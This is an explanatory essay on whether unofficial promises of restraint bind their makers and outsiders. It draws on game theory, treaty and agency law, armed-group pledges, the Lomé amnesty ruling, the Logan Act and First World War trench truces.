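# When Promises Made Without Authority Bind Others: Unofficial Agreements in Conflicts and Safety Regimes

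## What it means for a promise to bind someone who did not make it

People and organisations with no power to make law often promise restraint in matters of war and safety. A rebel group may pledge to give up landmines. Private citizens of two hostile countries may draft terms for a ceasefire, scientists may agree not to run a risky kind of experiment, and companies that develop artificial intelligence may promise to hold back a dangerous system. The danger usually depends on others too, such as the opposing army, a laboratory abroad or a competitor. Whether such a promise can bind them is partly a question of law and partly one of political science and game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each actor's best choice depends on what the others choose.

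An invented case shows the difficulty. Three companies, A, B and C, quarry stone from the same hillside. All three use explosives, and in the rainy months a blast can bring the slope down on the pits and on the village below. A and B agree to stop blasting from November to March. Nobody asked C. None of the three owns or governs the others, and no public rule covers the matter. Does the agreement bind? The word runs four questions together:

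1. Does the promise legally bind A and B? That is, does it create a duty that a court or other legal body would recognise?
2. Do A and B in fact stop blasting?
3. Does the promise legally bind C?
4. Does it constrain C? That is, does it change what C finds worth doing, with or without a legal duty?

The answers to these questions can occur in almost any combination. A and B may sign an enforceable contract and blast anyway, or make an unenforceable agreement and keep it for thirty winters. C normally has no legal duty to stop, since agreements do not bind outsiders by default, but it may stop anyway because winter blasting is no longer profitable. C may also blast more than before, because stone runs short in winter when A and B are idle and the price rises.

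People can easily mistake evidence on one of these questions for an answer to another. Three quiet winters at A and B are good evidence about A and B, but not about C. Somebody would have to check what C did and why, because C might have stopped for lack of orders.

A and B have made a commitment, which is a stated promise to act or refrain from acting, made so that others will rely on it. Both are signatories even if they only shook hands. C is an outsider, or third party, because the agreement affects it but it has not joined. Authority is the legal power to bind the people whom a promise concerns. The county's mining inspectorate has that power over all three quarries, while A and B have none over C. If the inspectorate later writes the winter stop into its permits, it adopts the promise. Adoption is the later acceptance of an unauthorised promise by someone who has the authority to make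 it.

The winter stop might also grow from a deal between two firms into what political scientists call a regime, with new quarries asking about it before they open and villagers taking it for granted. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which actors' expectations converge in a given area. Krasner was writing about states, but the definition also applies to companies and armed groups. Unlike an agreement, which can be a one-off, a regime outlasts particular bargains and makes new ones easier, and its participants act on some sense of obligation beyond their immediate interest. Krasner's account also helps interpret breaches. If C blasts at night and denies it, C weakens the regime without challenging the norm, whereas blasting at noon and declaring the winter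 stop void would challenge the norm.

Not everyone accepts that regimes have any effect of their own. Krasner reports the view of Susan Strange, a contributor to the volume he was introducing, that such arrangements collapse as soon as bargaining power or perceived interests shift, so the concept only hides the power and interests underneath. One test of her objection is whether the restraint survives a winter when blasting has become profitable. Krasner himself concedes that regimes are scarce in security matters, where one side's gain is closer to being the other's loss.

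### Why anyone would believe the promise

B has to decide whether to trust A before sending its own crews home. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a promise persuades when the promiser would lose something by breaking it, and much later work builds on this idea.

Schelling's example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 in all, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see this. The bet has changed the buyer's incentives so that his statement is now true. Schelling draws from such cases the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the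 power to bind oneself".

Schelling points out a weakness in the device. The seller can offer the person who holds the bet a modest sum to let the buyer off. The firmness of a commitment therefore depends on how hard it is to reach or tempt the person who can release the promiser. When A makes a promise to B, B can release A. If the two firms tire of the winter stop, they can agree to end it, and neither C nor the village has any say, however much they have come to rely on it.

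Courts are the usual means of making a breach expensive. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Schelling explains that this right gives a company the power to promise, because people will lend to it or sign a contract with it if they could take it to court afterwards. Parties without authority often lack this power. A rebel group can seldom offer its enemy a court in which to claim damages, and an open letter from forty scientists would rarely count as a contract.

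They have to make a breach worse for themselves in some other way. Slantchev (2014), in lecture notes on credible commitments, lists three methods: reducing one's own freedom of action, altering future payoffs, and manipulating risk. A could lease out its drilling rigs until April, or deposit money that the village keeps if A blasts. Very often, though, a promiser has only its reputation to pledge. Schelling observes that the audience must then know what was promised and be able to see what the promiser did. Everyone in the valley can hear a blast, so people can check a promise of "no blasting" but not one of "blasting with due care". Schelling notes that parties may therefore have to base their bargain on something observable, even when it isn't quite what they care about, which on the hillside is the stability of the slope.

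The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper for their shared economics prize, states that easily reversed commitments will not win large concessions. But a firmer promise is not always better. The paper adds that if both sides make irreversible commitments that cannot both stand, the result may be a harmful breakdown.

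### Payoffs, repetition and free riding

Game theory has terms for describing what holds A and B to their word and what might tempt C. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to an actor, counting everything the actor cares about. A's payoff from a secret blast in January is the value of the stone, minus the risk of a landslide and whatever A would lose if B found out.

How much A stands to lose depends on whether A and B will face the same choice again next winter. Aumann's prize lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), describes repetition as a kind of enforcement mechanism. In a repeated game, where the same players meet again and again, a player who cheats now can expect punishment later, so cooperation can be worthwhile even when it would not be in a single encounter. This works only if the players are patient enough to care about the future. Schelling had already noticed that people can get some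 of the same effect by dividing one large bargain into small ones. A and B might stop production for two weeks at a time, each watching the other, so that neither risks losing more than two weeks' production if the other cheats.

An agreement is self-enforcing when each signatory keeps it because it would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes agreements in which the parties, rather than an outside judge, decide whether anyone has cheated and what the damage was. Their only remedy is to end the agreement. On the hillside, if A blasts, B responds by resuming its own blasting. The threat of this may well keep A from blasting, but if B carries it out, the village suffers from B's blasting as well as A's. It also gives B no way to restrain C, which never accepted anything that B could now withdraw.

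The agreement still affects C. A spillover, or externality, is a benefit or harm that an agreement causes for those outside it. C benefits from a steadier slope above its own pit, but it is harmed if the railway stops running in winter because A and B have nothing to ship.

If C enjoys the steadier slope but keeps blasting, it is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases in which people contribute resources from "constraint" cases, in which they contribute by holding back, as with limits on pollution. Most promises that matter for war and safety are of the constraint kind. The temptation to free ride can also prevent an agreement, because A and B may never make one if they expect C to keep blasting.

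The temptation is strongest where one actor's choice has little effect on what the others do. That may not be the case with only three quarries. If C's blasting would lead A and B to resume work, C would lose its steady slope, so it might do better to stop. The encyclopedia quotes David Hume on why numbers matter. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part, but a thousand neighbours will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. A few large outsiders therefore pose a different problem from many small ones.

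### Authority over outsiders, and over one's own side

A and B obviously have no authority over C. Whoever speaks for A may also have no authority over A, but this is easier to overlook.

Suppose A's geologist made the promise after working it out with B's geologist at a conference, and neither had a mandate from the owners. B cannot rely on the promise even if A's geologist is sincere, because the decision is not hers to make. National leaders face a milder version of this problem. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes how leaders must win ratification, formal or informal, from their constituents for what they negotiate abroad, and so play a domestic and an international game at the same time. A private negotiator faces an earlier obstacle, since she first needs somebody in office to take up her terms.

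Or suppose that the owner of A signed, but his foremen, who earn by the tonne, ignore him. This problem can be severe in armed groups. Lidow (2016) describes rebel leaders who motivate their top commanders with immediate cash and credible promises of future rewards, and commanders who may be tempted to use their weapons and men for personal profit. Keefer, of the World Bank's research group, argues that studies of conflict have concentrated on whether opposing groups can trust each other's assurances and have paid less attention to commitments between leaders and their own members, although these affect a group's ability to make agreements with anyone else.

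Increasing the penalty for a breach helps when the promiser can keep the promise but is tempted to break it. It helps much less when the promiser cannot keep it. If a breach would make A's head office forfeit a deposit, that will not stop a foreman who pays none of it, though it may lead head office to watch its foremen more closely.

Weak authority can be an advantage in bargaining. Schelling describes union officials who want a wage of $2, expect an offer of $1.60, and stir up their members until the officials visibly could not settle for less than $2 even if they wished to. They reduce their own authority to make their refusal credible, but this becomes a disadvantage when they need to make a promise. Schelling lists a union's inability to obligate itself to a no-strike pledge among the obstacles that may prevent a bargain altogether.

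Adoption can fill either gap, but each requires a different body to adopt the terms. When A's board accepts the geologist's terms, B has a promise from A, not just from one of its employees. The board's acceptance does not bind C, because the inspectorate would have to adopt the terms for that.

### How the promise can reach C

What A and B have done may have legal consequences for C under an existing rule, without anyone making a new decision about the agreement. If courts in that country judge carelessness partly by the normal practice of the trade, and the winter stop has become normal practice, C's continued blasting may count against C after a landslide.

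The agreement can also change C's payoffs. The idle railway makes winter stone harder to sell, which gives C a reason to stop, but the higher price of stone gives it a reason to carry on. Which effect is larger depends on the particular market. A and B may try to persuade C to stop by making a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only if named others do the same. They will stop if C stops, and otherwise they will carry on. Schelling observes of a similar case that such a commitment is both a promise and a threat. C has to believe both parts, because it can free ride if it thinks A and B will stop regardless, and it has nothing to gain by stopping if it thinks they will blast regardless.

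Reputation works through comparison. While all three quarries blasted, none stood out. Once two have stopped, villagers and customers can ask C why it has not. How much C is harmed by being asked depends on how much it needs their goodwill and whether they can hear its explosions.

C has no legal duty to follow the terms until the inspectorate adopts them. The duty then comes from the permit, so it would survive even if A and B abandoned their agreement. The inspectorate is also free to change the terms before adopting them, or to ignore them.

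Finally, C depends on others who can set conditions, such as its insurer, its bank and the firm that sells it explosives. The insurer may conclude from what A and B have done that winter blasting is an avoidable risk, and refuse to cover it. C would still have no legal duty to stop, but to continue it would have to blast uninsured or find another insurer. If another insurer is easy to find, C is under little pressure to stop.

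## What the law says about authority and third parties

Quarry C would normally have a legal duty only if it, or someone with authority over it, had consented. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, contains the main written rules on consent for states. It applies only to written agreements between states, so it does not govern a pledge by a rebel group or a company. Lawyers still draw analogies from it when they argue about armed groups.

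### Who can speak for a state

Under Article 7, a person represents a state in making a treaty if he produces "full powers", a document in which the competent authority names him as the state's representative. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need this document. An ambassador can settle the wording of a treaty with the country where she is posted, but needs full powers to commit her state to it. The document is also unnecessary if the practice of the states concerned or other circumstances show that they meant to treat someone as a representative without it.

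Under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an act by someone without authority to represent a state in concluding a treaty has no legal effect unless that state afterwards confirms it. At Stresa in 1951, a delegate signed a convention on the naming of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although only Norway had authorised him. Later ratification made up for his lack of authority. Two retired diplomats who draft a ceasefire at a university seminar have even less standing than he did, since neither government sent them. Their text commits nobody, but Article 8 doesn't stop the governments from taking it up.

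A minister may also hold the right office but violate his own country's constitution by signing a treaty. Under Article 46, the state can escape the treaty on that ground only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. Other states can therefore usually rely on a foreign minister's signature without studying his country's constitution.

### States that did not sign

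Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, a duty arises only if the parties intend their treaty to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. For a right, Article 36 presumes that the third state consents until it indicates otherwise. If the three quarries were states and C stayed silent, C could gain the right to use a drainage channel that A and B had dug for all three, but it would have no duty under their treaty to stop blasting.

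Once a third state has accepted a duty, Article 37 requires its consent before the parties change or cancel that duty, unless they all agreed otherwise. But the parties can withdraw a third state's right without its consent, unless it is established that they meant the right to be irrevocable.

Article 38 also allows a treaty rule to bind a state that never accepted the treaty, if the rule becomes customary international law. Custom arises when states generally follow a practice and regard it as legally required. The state's duty then comes from the custom and would survive the end of the treaty. Because custom depends mainly on what states do, private parties contribute to it chiefly by changing how states act.

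### Agents in private law

Companies, trade associations and scientific societies make their promises under national law. In common-law countries, the law of agency decides when one person's promise binds another. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement, a summary of US agency law, distinguishes between actual authority, apparent authority and ratification. A's geologist, who agreed the winter stop with her counterpart from B, could bind A in any of these ways.

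Actual authority depends on what the principal, the person or company represented, has conveyed to the agent. If A's board told the geologist to agree to a winter stop, or she reasonably understood that the board wanted one, her promise binds A.

Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led the other side to believe. Suppose A's board gave its geologist no instructions this time, but had sent her to sign the last three agreements with B. B may reasonably believe that she can sign a fourth, and A cannot avoid the agreement by producing an internal memo that says she lacked authority. B's belief must be based on something A's board did, so the geologist's own assurance that she speaks for the board is not enough.

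If the board later ratifies the geologist's promise, it takes effect as though she had had authority from the start. She must have acted, or claimed to act, on A's behalf, and the board must know the material facts and accept the whole bargain before B withdraws. If she promised only in her own name, the board has nothing to ratify, though it can still make its own promise on the same terms. Either ratification or a new promise would count as adoption. If the board refuses, B may be able to recover its losses from the geologist, since a person who claims authority she lacks can be liable to those who relied on the claim.

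Full powers are the treaty-law counterpart of actual authority, and confirmation under Article 8 resembles ratification. Apparent authority has a rougher equivalent in Article 46, which protects states that rely on a minister's office. None of these rules lets A and B bind C, because C never appointed either of them as its agent or led others to believe it had. C might be bound if all three belonged to a trade association whose rules let it contract for its members, but membership alone does not usually give an association that power.

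### When one state's word is enough

A state can also bind itself without a treaty partner. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, over French nuclear tests in the atmosphere above the South Pacific. During 1974 French leaders announced that the current series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The ICJ held in its *Nuclear Tests* judgments that December that these announcements legally bound France. The court concluded that Australia and New Zealand now had what they had sued for, and it never ruled on whether the tests were lawful.

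The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later drew general rules from this and other cases in its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). The binding force of a declaration rests on good faith. If a state makes a public declaration and shows that it intends to be bound, other states may rely on the declaration and demand that the state honor it. Nobody has to accept the promise first, and the form hardly matters. France had made its declarations through a communiqué, a diplomatic note, a letter, a press conference and a speech to the UN General Assembly. The Commission observes that perhaps none of these would have bound France on its own, but the ICJ treated them as a whole.

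The speaker must have the power to commit the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have this power through their office, and a state may authorise others to commit it within their fields. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister acknowledged Venezuela's sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands in a diplomatic note. Colombia later set the note aside in domestic law because the minister had lacked authority to write it, but did not challenge the commitment internationally.

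The declaration must also be clear and specific, and the International Law Commission's principles resolve doubts about its scope in the promiser's favour. When France announced underground nuclear tests in 1995, New Zealand went back to the ICJ but failed, because the 1974 case had concerned tests in the atmosphere. Sometimes a state does not intend to be bound. In 1995 the five recognised nuclear powers made statements to countries without nuclear weapons, but those countries doubted that the statements were commitments. The Commission thought the content of the statements justified the doubts.

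A state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on the declaration's terms, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. The declaration creates no duty for other states unless they clearly accept one. China, for example, had made no promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and continued to do so until 1980.

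### When an armed group promises

The Commission wrote its principles for states. Humanitarian law, which limits how parties fight, covers armed groups mainly through Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The article sets minimum rules for wars inside a country, such as bans on murder, torture and hostage-taking, and binds every party to the conflict, including rebels. It also encourages the parties to bring other parts of the Conventions into force between themselves by "special agreements". In May 1992, for example, representatives of the warring sides in Bosnia and Herzegovina agreed, at the invitation of the International Committee of the Red Cross, to apply many rules written for wars between states.

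Such an agreement commits those who make it and no other armed group. Governments might fear that signing one would give rebels standing, so common Article 3 ends with a clause providing that its application does not affect the parties' legal status.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, goes further, but only for wars in which a people fights colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime. Under Article 96(3), the authority representing such a people may send a declaration to the Swiss government, which keeps the treaty's official records. The Geneva Conventions and the Protocol then apply equally to both sides. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, made such a declaration in June 2015. It was the first that Switzerland had accepted. Switzerland circulated it to the member states, and Morocco objected. Switzerland's role is to receive and circulate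 documents, so circulating the declaration did not settle whether it was valid.

If the declaration was valid, a non-state body changed the legal duties of Morocco, the state it was fighting. But by joining the Protocol in 2011, Morocco had accepted that an eligible movement could do this. Article 96(3) has no such effect on a state that has not joined the Protocol.

Most promises by armed groups fall outside Article 96(3). A group may announce that it will spare schools or release its child soldiers, or sign a written pledge such as a Deed of Commitment. Legal scholars disagree about whether such promises create a new legal duty or only record what the group intends.

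Eva Kassoti, a scholar of international law, argued in 2017 that people confuse having duties under international law with having the power to make it. An individual, for example, can go to prison for a war crime but cannot conclude a treaty. Similarly, an armed group that has duties because states imposed them cannot necessarily create more by announcing them. Article 96(3) arguably supports her, since states would hardly have needed a special clause for a few kinds of conflict if every armed group already had this power. On this view, a declaration can still be useful as evidence at a later trial, where it may help show that the leaders knew the rules and could give orders about them.

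Sergeev, in *Unilateral Law and Non-State Actors*, defends the opposite position, which he calls "unilateral law". The ICJ held France to its word because France had shown an intention to be bound, and Sergeev sees no rule that allows only states to make law this way. He proposes three conditions: the actor must be of significant weight, other international actors must at least partly recognise what it has done, and it must have legitimate grounds for claiming legal effect. The special agreements in common Article 3 give his position some support, because states there invited armed groups to bring rules into force by consent. So does Article 3 of the Vienna Convention, which preserves any legal force that agreements with "other subjects of international law" may have.

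Sergeev's main example is weaker. In 2010 the ICJ advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law. But Sergeev reports that the judges narrowed the question to exclude the declaration's legal consequences, so the opinion doesn't show that the declaration created a legal rule.

Bellal and Heffes, in *'Yes, I Do'*, argue for consent on more practical grounds. They doubt that a group will feel much commitment to rules its enemy accepted on its behalf, and expect more compliance if its own acceptance counts. Some groups accept more humanitarian rules than their government has. Heffes was working for Geneva Call, which collects Deeds of Commitment, so he knew these groups well but also had a professional stake in the value of their signatures. Their argument is a good reason to ask groups to sign, but a weaker reason to call the result law, since a group may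 feel that a pledge is its own even if no court would enforce it.

The dispute is about whether the group has legally bound itself, and the answer makes little difference to outsiders. Even Sergeev holds that the consent rule in Article 34 extends to unilateral acts, so in his view a group's declaration cannot impose duties on others without their agreement.

### The Lomé amnesty

In July 1999 the government of Sierra Leone signed a peace agreement in Lomé, Togo, with the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel army that had begun its war in 1991. In Article IX the government promised to pardon all combatants and to ensure they would face no "official or judicial action" for what they had done in pursuit of their objectives. Parliament ratified the agreement eight days later. The UN's representative also signed, but added that the UN did not understand the amnesty to cover genocide, crimes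 against humanity, war crimes or other serious violations of humanitarian law.

The peace did not hold. In June 2000 President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah wrote to the UN Security Council that the RUF had resumed its atrocities and abducted over 500 peacekeepers, and asked for a court. The UN and Sierra Leone created one by treaty in 2002. Under Article 10 of its statute, an amnesty did not bar prosecution for the international crimes within the court's jurisdiction. Two of the accused, Morris Kallon of the RUF and Brima Bazzy Kamara of an allied junta, argued that the Lomé promise protected them. In March 2004 the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone (2004) ruled against both.

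The judges first asked what kind of agreement Lomé was. Defence lawyers called it a treaty because six states and several international organisations had signed it alongside the two sides. The judges replied that these signatories were only "moral guarantors" and had taken on no legal obligation. Writing about a similar accord in Angola, the Dutch jurist Peter Kooijmans had argued that rebels who sign a settlement the UN has mediated and co-signed also commit themselves to the UN. The Security Council had indeed imposed sanctions when the Angolan rebels broke their word. The judges answered that the Council imposes such sanctions under its UN Charter powers, in response to a threat to peace and not as a remedy for breach of the agreement.

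In the judges' view, the RUF could not make a treaty in any case. Humanitarian law bound it, but that did not give it the capacity to conclude international agreements. They saw no evidence that any other state had recognised the RUF as a body it could have legal relations with, or that Sierra Leone saw it as more than a faction within the country. The agreement could still create duties under Sierra Leone's own law, but the judges left that question aside.

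On Article 10, the judges held that they could not strike down a provision of the treaty that had created their court unless it conflicted with a peremptory norm, a rule of international law that no treaty may override. They also rejected the claim that Sierra Leone had broken its promise by agreeing to Article 10. They reasoned that a government should be presumed to promise only what is within its power, so "official or judicial action" had to mean action by Sierra Leone, not by the international community.

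The judges then turned to universal jurisdiction, the principle that any state may prosecute certain grave crimes wherever they took place. Sierra Leone could give up its own right to prosecute, but not the rights of other states. A state cannot consign to "oblivion and forgetfulness" a crime that other states have the right to prosecute.

Kallon's remaining argument was that prosecuting him would be unfair, and an abuse of process that the court could halt, because he had acted in good faith on the promise. The judges agreed that courts can halt abusive prosecutions. They quoted with approval an earlier ruling that it could be an abuse to prosecute people who had relied on a promised pardon and met its conditions. But Article 10 barred them from halting a case solely because of an amnesty, and the prosecutor was independent of the government that had made the promise.

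Sierra Leone's government had authority over its own courts, and its parliament had ratified the agreement it signed. But the government had no authority over other states, so its promise was only partly authorised.

Amnesty International, in *Special Court for Sierra Leone* (2004), welcomed the refusal to recognise the amnesty but had concerns about parts of the reasoning. Meisenberg, who had worked at the court the year before, gave a detailed critique in *Legality of amnesties in international humanitarian law* (2004). He did not defend blanket amnesties but objected to how the judges had reached their result.

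He objected that the judges never showed that universal jurisdiction covers war crimes in a civil war. The precedents they cited concerned crimes against humanity, war crimes in wars between states, and the immunity of officials. He also found them inconsistent about customary law. They accepted that a state breaks no customary rule by passing an amnesty law for such crimes, yet held that the amnesty breached a duty to the international community as a whole. They then claimed discretion to give the amnesty little or no weight because it went against the direction in which customary law was developing.

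Meisenberg also argued that universal jurisdiction was largely irrelevant, because the court drew its powers primarily from Sierra Leone, and a state can transfer only the powers it has. But a government that promises not to prosecute keeps its jurisdiction, just as a man who promises not to sell his house still owns it. If he sells it anyway, he has broken his word, but the buyer may well own the house. The judges reasoned similarly, holding that the question was whether the promise could deprive the court of jurisdiction, not whether it bound the government.

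That answer does not settle whether the government broke its word, and here Meisenberg's criticism is harder to answer. The court had no police, so Sierra Leone's authorities arrested the accused and handed them over. That is hard to see as anything other than "official action" by Sierra Leone. The decision therefore supports the court's power to try the accused better than it supports the claim that the government kept its promise. A rebel leader who reads it would learn that an amnesty does not protect him from foreign or international courts, and that the government that granted it may help deliver him to one.

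### Members, splinter groups and successors

The judges at Freetown took it as settled that humanitarian law bound the RUF. Lawyers broadly agree that it binds armed groups but disagree about why. The reason matters when a group splits, recruits new fighters or takes power. Bellal and Heffes review the main theories.

The first two theories do not require the group's consent. Under the theory of effective sovereignty, which appears in the Red Cross commentary of 1952 on the Geneva Conventions, a group that claims to represent the country inherits its treaties, as a new government would. The theory does not cover a group that controls territory but makes no such claim. Under the theory of legislative jurisdiction, a state's power to make law for its people lets it bind all of them when it ratifies a treaty, including those who later take up arms against it. Critics object that this second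 theory treats a group's duties as if they were its members' duties. An ordinary individual can hardly fulfill a duty to care for children in a war zone or to run a lawful prison. It is also unclear which state's law would apply when a group fights across two borders, or when a state fights it on foreign soil.

A third theory, which the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese proposed for a later treaty on civil wars, applies the Vienna Convention's rule on third parties. The states that made the treaty must have intended to bind armed groups, and the group must accept. Its conduct, codes of discipline and public declarations can count as acceptance, so it need not sign anything. A fourth theory relies on custom, and the Special Court found it convincing for common Article 3. Marco Sassòli, a specialist in humanitarian law, would let armed groups' own practice help form the custom. That remains a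 minority view, and the International Law Commission's rapporteur on custom has rejected it.

The theories suggest different answers about the people who typically cause trouble after a promise:

| Theory | Members | Splinter group | Successor government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective sovereignty | Covered through a group that claims to represent the country | Covered only if it makes the same claim | Inherits the state's treaties |
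| Legislative jurisdiction | Covered because the state can make law for them | Its fighters remain covered | Inherits the state's treaties |
| Consent | Covered through their leaders' acceptance | Must accept for itself | Unclear whether the group's earlier promises carry over |
| Custom | Covered by customary rules | Covered once it is itself a party to the conflict | Covered as a state |

Only consent can explain why a promise that goes beyond existing law is binding. Suppose an armed group gives up landmines although its state has joined no treaty against them and no customary rule forbids them. If a commander then leaves with half the fighters, the other three theories give him no duty to keep the promise, and under the consent theory he can reply that he never made it. Letting armed groups help make customary law would not solve this either. As Bellal and Heffes report, the legal scholar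 Katharine Fortin points out that armed groups are transitory, so later groups may feel no attachment to rules that earlier ones helped write.

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the conduct of an insurgent movement that becomes the new government counts as conduct of the state. The state is therefore responsible for what the rebels did during the war, but this does not make every pledge they made binding on the state. The new government can remove doubt about a pledge by adopting it.

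### The Logan Act

A private person who negotiates with a foreign government may be committing a crime, even though the terms they agree on bind nobody. The US Congress passed the Logan Act in 1799, after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, had gone to Paris on his own initiative to ease an undeclared naval war with France. The act forbids US citizens to communicate with a foreign government or its agents without authority from the United States, if they intend to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US measures. The maximum prison sentence is three years. Federal criminal law defines "foreign government" to include a body of insurgents in a country with which the United States is at peace.

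Only two indictments under the Logan Act are known, and neither led to a conviction. The first, in 1803, was of a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article in favour of a separate western nation allied with France. The second, in 1852, was of a businessman who had written to the president of Mexico about a railway project. In 1964 a federal judge in New York remarked that the Act's wording was probably too vague to be constitutional, but he did not decide the point.

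The Act punishes the negotiator but does not address whether the agreement she negotiated is valid. A US court might refuse to enforce a contract if making it was a crime, but private peace terms are rarely enforceable contracts. They already lack legal force because the people who drafted them had no authority. A government that likes the terms can therefore adopt them, whether or not the person who negotiated them broke the law.

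## How a deal survives between its signatories when others stay outside

A and B may keep the winter stop because each expects the other to retaliate for a breach, but an outsider can upset the arrangement without meaning to. Suppose B's watchman hears a blast one January night and cannot tell which pit it came from. If C fired it and B blames A, the winter stop may end even though A and B both kept it.

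### The repeated-game condition

A and B face the same choice every winter. Four letters stand for what A can get from a single winter:

- T (temptation): A blasts while B holds back.
- R (reward): both hold back.
- P (punishment): both blast, as they would after the deal broke down.
- S (the "sucker's payoff"): A holds back while B blasts.

If T > R > P > S, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. A earns more this winter by blasting, whatever B does, but both firms earn more if neither blasts than if both do.

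Suppose B threatens that if A breaks the deal, B will blast every winter from then on. The threat works only if A cares enough about later winters. Game theorists measure this with δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much A values a payoff next winter, as a fraction of the same payoff now. δ is low if A is impatient or doubts that the two firms will still be neighbours.

If A keeps the deal, it gets R every winter, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ). If A breaks the deal, it gets T once and P in every later winter, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good when

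δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is what A gains from one winter of cheating, and the denominator is how far A's payoff falls once B starts to retaliate. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, keeping the deal and breaking it are both worth 6 to A.

Now add C. Suppose that each winter there is a probability ε (epsilon) that C does something for which one signatory blames the other, and that this ends the deal for good. Call the value of keeping the deal V. A gets R this winter. After that, the deal continues with probability 1−ε and collapses into P with probability ε, so

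V = R + δ[(1−ε)V + εP/(1−δ)].

Comparing V with the value of breaking the deal gives a stricter condition:

δ(1−ε) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the same payoffs and ε = 0.3, A now needs a δ of at least 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If ε is 0.5 or more, no δ below 1 is enough.

C therefore damages the deal even in winters when it does nothing. If A's δ is 0.6, A would keep the deal without C but cheat with ε at 0.3, because a deal that may collapse anyway is less worth protecting. A more patient A would keep its word, but the deal would still end eventually, since at ε = 0.3 somebody wrongly blames a partner after a little over three winters on average.

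C's blasting does not have this effect if it harms A equally every winter, whether or not the deal stands, because T, R and P all fall by the same amount and the threshold stays at 0.5. The deal is harder to sustain if C hurts A only when A holds back, for example by taking its winter customers, because then only R falls. If R drops from 3 to 2.5, the threshold rises to about 0.63, and if it drops to 1, the deal is worth nothing to A. So an outsider can be very destructive without weakening the signatories' reasons for keeping their deal, provided that they can tell its acts from each other's and that restraint does not make them easier to hurt.

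Permanent breakdown is also the harshest response available. A and B could investigate before retaliating, or retaliate for one winter and then stop. Either would reduce the harm from a false accusation, but a lighter punishment deters less, so they would have to choose how much deterrence to give up.

### Truces in the trenches

Soldiers on the Western Front in the First World War made many deals of this kind with the enemy, all without authority. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed the practice, known as "live and let live", from diaries, letters and memoirs covering nearly all of the 57 British divisions. According to the publisher's account of his *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, soldiers spent 90% of their time in combat on small-scale fighting rather than in the great battles, and in this small-scale fighting they could choose how hard to fight. Axelrod's *The Evolution of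 Cooperation* (1984) used Ashworth's material to test the theory of repeated games.

In Axelrod's account, the players were battalions of about a thousand men facing each other across 100 to 400 yards. Each wanted to weaken the other in case headquarters ordered a major battle, so T was greater than R. But each also preferred mutual quiet to mutual killing, so R was greater than P. The generals had different payoffs. The Allied command in particular was fighting a war of attrition, in which equal losses on both sides counted as progress because Germany would run out of men first.

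Restraint appeared once the lines stopped moving and the same units faced each other for long periods. In some places it began because both sides fetched their rations at the same hour after dark. In others, heavy rain made attacks impossible for a while, and the quiet continued when the weather improved. Some units arranged truces by shouting. Their commanders had foreseen this. On 5 December 1914 General Smith-Dorrien, who commanded a British corps, banned "unofficial armistices" in an order reproduced in Jones's *Where did Vera Brittain serve in France during the First World War?*, but many of his men ignored it at Christmas. The armies then court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, and spoken truces became rare.

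Unspoken truces were harder to suppress. A unit could leave the enemy's supply road alone and wait to see whether the enemy did the same. It could also fire in a way that satisfied its officers but harmed nobody. One German soldier recalled a British gun that fired at seven every evening, so regularly that his comrades could set their watches by it and crept out to watch the shell burst. Snipers shot holes in cottage walls to show what they could do if the truce ended. A unit that broke the local rules could expect two or three shots for each of its own. This retaliation was less drastic than the permanent breakdown in the formula, and Axelrod thinks it usually died down because the unit that broke the rules could choose not to fire back.

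A fresh battalion took over the trench about every eight days. Its men had promised nothing, but the departing troops explained the local understandings to them, sometimes saying only that the Germans would leave them alone if left alone. The Germans could retaliate against whoever was in the trench, so the newcomers had good reason to listen, and no legal rule was needed to bind them to the earlier promise.

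The artillery were not part of the bargain, and they had less to gain from quiet because they sat well behind the line, where enemy infantry could hardly reach them. The infantry tried to win them over by sharing delicacies with their forward observers and telling new ones that they hoped they would not start trouble. This did not always work. A British officer recalled that men from both sides were standing in full view on their parapets when a salvo landed between them. Everyone dived for cover, and the British began to swear at the Germans. Then a German from a Saxon unit climbed back up and shouted that his side was very sorry and hoped nobody was hurt, and he blamed the "damned Prussian artillery".

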